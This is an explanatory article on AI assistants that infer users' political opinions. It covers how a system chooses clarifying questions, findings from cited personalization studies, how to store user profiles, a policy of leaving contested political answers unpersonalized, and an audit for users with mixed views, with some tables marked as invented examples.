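The predictions correlate with each user's answers at 0.98 or more across the three questions, because both users like road repairs and dislike the bread tax. But the predictions are the same for both users, so they can't show which one favors childcare more. To adapt to individual users, an assistant needs predictions that correlate with different people's answers to the same question.

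The gap is probably too large for the choice of measure to explain all of it. On questions with ordered answer options, Park and colleagues now report a correlation of 0.64 between simulated and real answers, using a statistic that corrects for coarse answer scales and tends to run higher than an ordinary correlation. But they also used a newer model, and their survey simulations predicted some answers from other answers in the same survey. Peng and colleagues had their twins answer new questions, often far from the personality tests and economic choices that made up most of the twins' information. Guessing a view on childcare from a remark about guns is closer to the harder task that Peng and colleagues set.

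### How a system can choose its next question

A system that decides to ask should pick the question whose answer would help most. The usual method starts with a probability for each opinion the user might hold. For each possible question, the system calculates how those probabilities would change after each possible answer, then asks the question that would reduce its uncertainty most on average. After the user replies, it updates the probabilities and repeats the process until no remaining question would help enough to justify asking it.

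A standard measure of uncertainty about a yes-or-no opinion is entropy:

*uncertainty = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)*

Entropy is 1 bit when the chances are even and 0 when the answer is certain. In the earlier invented table, the user has a 54% chance of favoring public childcare after her remark about guns, so the entropy is 0.995 bits. Suppose the system can ask one of two questions, and she is equally likely to answer yes or no to either.

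| Question | Chance she favors childcare if she says yes | Chance if she says no | Expected reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you want lower taxes? | 44% | 64% | 0.03 bits |
| Should the government help parents pay for childcare? | 84% | 24% | 0.28 bits |

The childcare question reduces uncertainty almost ten times as much as the tax question. It also changes what the system should do, because the best guess then has an 84% or 76% chance of being right, depending on the answer, and both are above the two-thirds threshold. After the tax question, the chance is at most 64%.

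A system designed to help the user with the childcare measure will ask about childcare, but one designed to learn as much as possible about her whole profile may ask whether she is conservative, since the answer slightly changes every prediction. Designers should choose the first aim, because the second favors questions about ideology and leads the system to apply the answers to everything else.

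How much a system infers from one answer also depends on how it stores its probabilities. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), which covers assistants that ask about users' preferences for a task, describes two designs. One assigns probabilities to complete candidate profiles, and the other gives every preference its own independent probability. With complete profiles, an answer about guns can rule out a profile and every other opinion in it, while with independent probabilities the same answer doesn't change the system's estimates about childcare. The measured relation between most political opinions lies between these two designs, much closer to the second.

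### Do the questions help?

Recent results suggest that systems can learn a new user's preferences from a few questions when some preferences strongly predict others. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, studied how people like explanations to be written, such as whether they want formal definitions or humor. Their system, CAPE, learns which preferences go together from other people's complete profiles, then asks a new user five questions. Its answers achieved 77% to 87% of the improvement possible with full knowledge of the user's preferences.

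Assuming average preferences, without asking anything, already achieved 72% to 82%, so the five questions added about four to six points. A small language model that the researchers simply told to ask informative questions achieved only 18% to 31%, far worse than not asking at all. Bose and colleagues also cite a test of leading models in which 29% of attempts to learn a user's preferences made the answer fit worse than a generic one.

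Other methods choose questions in a similar way. *BED-LLM* (2025) produced better-rated film recommendations than a model that had only been prompted to ask questions. *GUIDE* (2026) compares questions by how much each is expected to reduce uncertainty about how a user would rank the options. It also keeps a separate record of conditional preferences that don't fit its numerical scales. A political assistant could use such a record to note that a user supports public childcare only if it covers night shifts.

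*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) provides the test closest to politics, using World Values Survey answers from the United States and Britain. The system achieved 44% of the improvement it would have got from a person's full set of answers after asking one question, and 94% after asking roughly 8 of 131 possible questions.

This is the best evidence here for inferring many opinions from a few answers, but the total improvement appears small. Xu and colleagues' comparison with an older questionnaire method implies that a full set of answers raised accuracy by only about three percentage points. The main pattern the system learned was religious traditionalism, which helps predict views on religion and sexual morality but is less obviously useful for a childcare measure. On a second survey, about medicine, science and risk, the system asked a quarter of the questions and kept 63% of the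 improvement.

Personalization helped overall on that second survey, but it lowered accuracy by 3.7 points where people held the majority opinion. Xu and colleagues suggest detecting such cases and not personalizing in them. They also suggest asking more questions of people whose answers don't fit the patterns the system has learned. This would suit users with mixed opinions, but they would have to answer more questions than users with typical party views to get the same quality of help.

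Most of these tests used simulated users or recorded survey answers, so they could not measure impatience, reluctance to discuss politics or answers that change. A system that looks efficient on recorded answers may ask more questions than real users will tolerate.

### A user profile without bundles

Once a user has answered, the assistant has to decide what to store. If it stores only the label "conservative", it loses what she said and is more likely to apply the label to every topic, so it is better to store her statement with the date. The table shows what a more careful profile could contain.

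| Entry | Source | What it may affect |
|---|---|---|
| Opposes stricter gun laws | She said so in March 2026, while planning a hunting trip | Questions about guns |
| Works nights | She said so in May 2026 | Any question where working hours matter |
| May prefer lower taxes (55%) | Inferred from the remark about guns | Nothing unless she confirms it |

If an assistant records when and in what context a user stated an opinion, it can recognize when the opinion may be out of date and is less likely to read too much into it. For example, someone who objects to a rule about hunting rifles may support background checks. Storing a statement about guns more accurately does not remove the privacy problem, because the statement is still sensitive political information.

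Keeping inferences separate from what the user said prevents the system from treating a guess as a fact. Otherwise, it could infer "prefers lower taxes" from the remark about guns, then count that remark twice by using both entries as independent evidence that she opposes public childcare. Bose and colleagues recommend that systems disclose when an answer relies on an inference and let users correct it.

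Some users may still defer to the system. Yun and colleagues showed participants the chat messages behind each inferred value. By the end of the study, 13 of the 20 were convinced that AI can understand human values, even though the model's predictions were often wrong. The researchers recommend adding friction to discourage such overreliance. For example, users could be asked "What do you think about childcare subsidies?" before they see the system's guess.

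When a user changes her mind about guns, the system should update its record of that view and leave the others alone, since Coppock and Green found no spillover from one issue to another. Language models may also overreact to new opinions. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026), 12 models simulated 341 people who saw other people's opinions and could then revise their own. The models changed their answers more than the people did, and 11 of the 12 moved more strongly toward other people's opinions. The models had only each person's demographics and personality, so a fuller profile might have made their answers more stable. Even so, a developer should not let a model rewrite a whole profile after one conversation.

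### Leaving contested political answers unpersonalized

A simpler policy is to keep stored and inferred political opinions out of answers to contested political questions. Everyone who asks about the childcare measure would then get the same arguments. The assistant could not slant its answer to suit the user's politics, whether or not it had guessed them correctly, and outsiders could check the answer for bias without seeing anyone's profile.

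This policy has drawbacks. A libertarian who has explained her principles at length may have to repeat them to get an argument that starts from them. A standard summary may mostly cover points she already knows. Some users will also find it strange that an assistant remembers their diet but seems to forget their politics.

Developers would have to decide which questions are contested, and that decision can be political. If they define the category too broadly, the assistant may treat a factual question about vaccines as a matter of opinion. Xu and colleagues argue that personalization should not apply to factual or safety-relevant content. That would at least keep facts the same for everyone, however developers define contested questions.

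A shared answer can also be biased. If it leaves out a good argument against the measure, every user misses that argument, while personalization might by chance have included it for some. But a shared mistake is easier to find and fix than thousands of different ones.

Developers can reduce these drawbacks by limiting the rule to political opinions. The assistant could still mention evening care to a user who works nights, explain a tax credit more simply to someone new to the subject, and answer users in their preferred language. It could also follow an explicit request for a libertarian argument. A user who wants to weigh a measure loses very little under this rule, because guessing her opinion would not have helped her. The rule would be too strict for a user who asks which campaigns might interest her. In that case, the assistant should use opinions she has stated on the issue or ask.

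The rule has to apply when the system retrieves memories, because once the remark about guns is in the prompt, an instruction to ignore it may not fully work.

### An audit for users with mixed opinions

A company can test whether its assistant relies on ideological bundles by comparing two groups of users who differ mainly in how well their opinions fit together. It should start with consenting users who have answered the same policy questions twice, a few weeks apart, so that it knows what they think and how stable their views are.

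The auditor gives the assistant four opinions from each person and hides the others. All four come from one party's bundle in the consistent group, while the mixed group has two from each party's bundle. The auditor matches the groups on age, sex, education, party and political knowledge, and presents the opinions in equally long conversations.

Next, the assistant answers questions about the hidden issues, both with and without access to the conversations. The auditor asks it to predict each person's opinion and separately asks for ordinary advice, because the advice can be balanced even if the prediction is wrong. Raters score how far each piece of advice leans to one side, without knowing which group the user belongs to. The auditor asks each question several times to measure how much the answers vary by chance.

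Suppose the results for the predictions look like this:

| | Consistent opinions | Mixed opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions by the assistant | 30% | 45% |
| Wrong predictions by a statistical model | 30% | 40% |
| Assistant's average confidence | 72% | 75% |
| Actual accuracy | 70% | 55% |

The assistant accounts for five points of the 15-point gap in errors. The other ten also appear in a statistical model fitted to survey data, because people with mixed opinions are harder to predict. A bigger problem is that the assistant's confidence is nearly right for the consistent group but 20 points too high for the mixed group, so it would act on many guesses that are not accurate enough to meet the threshold. The auditor would need roughly 350 people in each group to reliably detect a ten-point difference in error rates.

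An audit can also check whether wrong predictions match the usual position of the person's party. Park and colleagues ran a similar test, comparing each simulated answer with the person's real answer and with a prediction based on demographics. Simulations built from short self-descriptions were 15.6 points closer to the demographic prediction than to the person's real answer, while those built from interviews and surveys were 3.6 points closer to the real answer. In an audit, errors mostly on the party's side would suggest that the system assumes bundles, while errors in both directions would suggest noise.

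The auditor should also compare the accuracy gap between groups with differences in how consistently people repeat their own answers. In Park and colleagues' study, accuracy differed by 7.9 points between the best- and worst-predicted ideological groups when the model had only demographic data, and by 5.2 points when it had interviews and surveys. People's agreement with their own earlier answers also differed by 5.2 points between groups, so the remaining accuracy gap may reflect less stable answers in some groups.

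Existing tests mostly compare demographic or ideological groups. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, found that surveys of digital twins were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults. A companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), adds that simulated respondents exaggerate differences between groups and give some answers almost unanimously. Comparing Republicans with Democrats can still miss the mistake of assuming that individuals hold coherent ideological bundles, because each party contains both voters with consistent views and voters with mixed ones.

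Finally, the auditor can change one of the four opinions and repeat the questions. If switching the user's view on guns changes the advice about childcare, the assistant is using the bundle assumption. The developer can then prevent the assistant from using opinions on one subject to answer questions about another, and repeat the audit.
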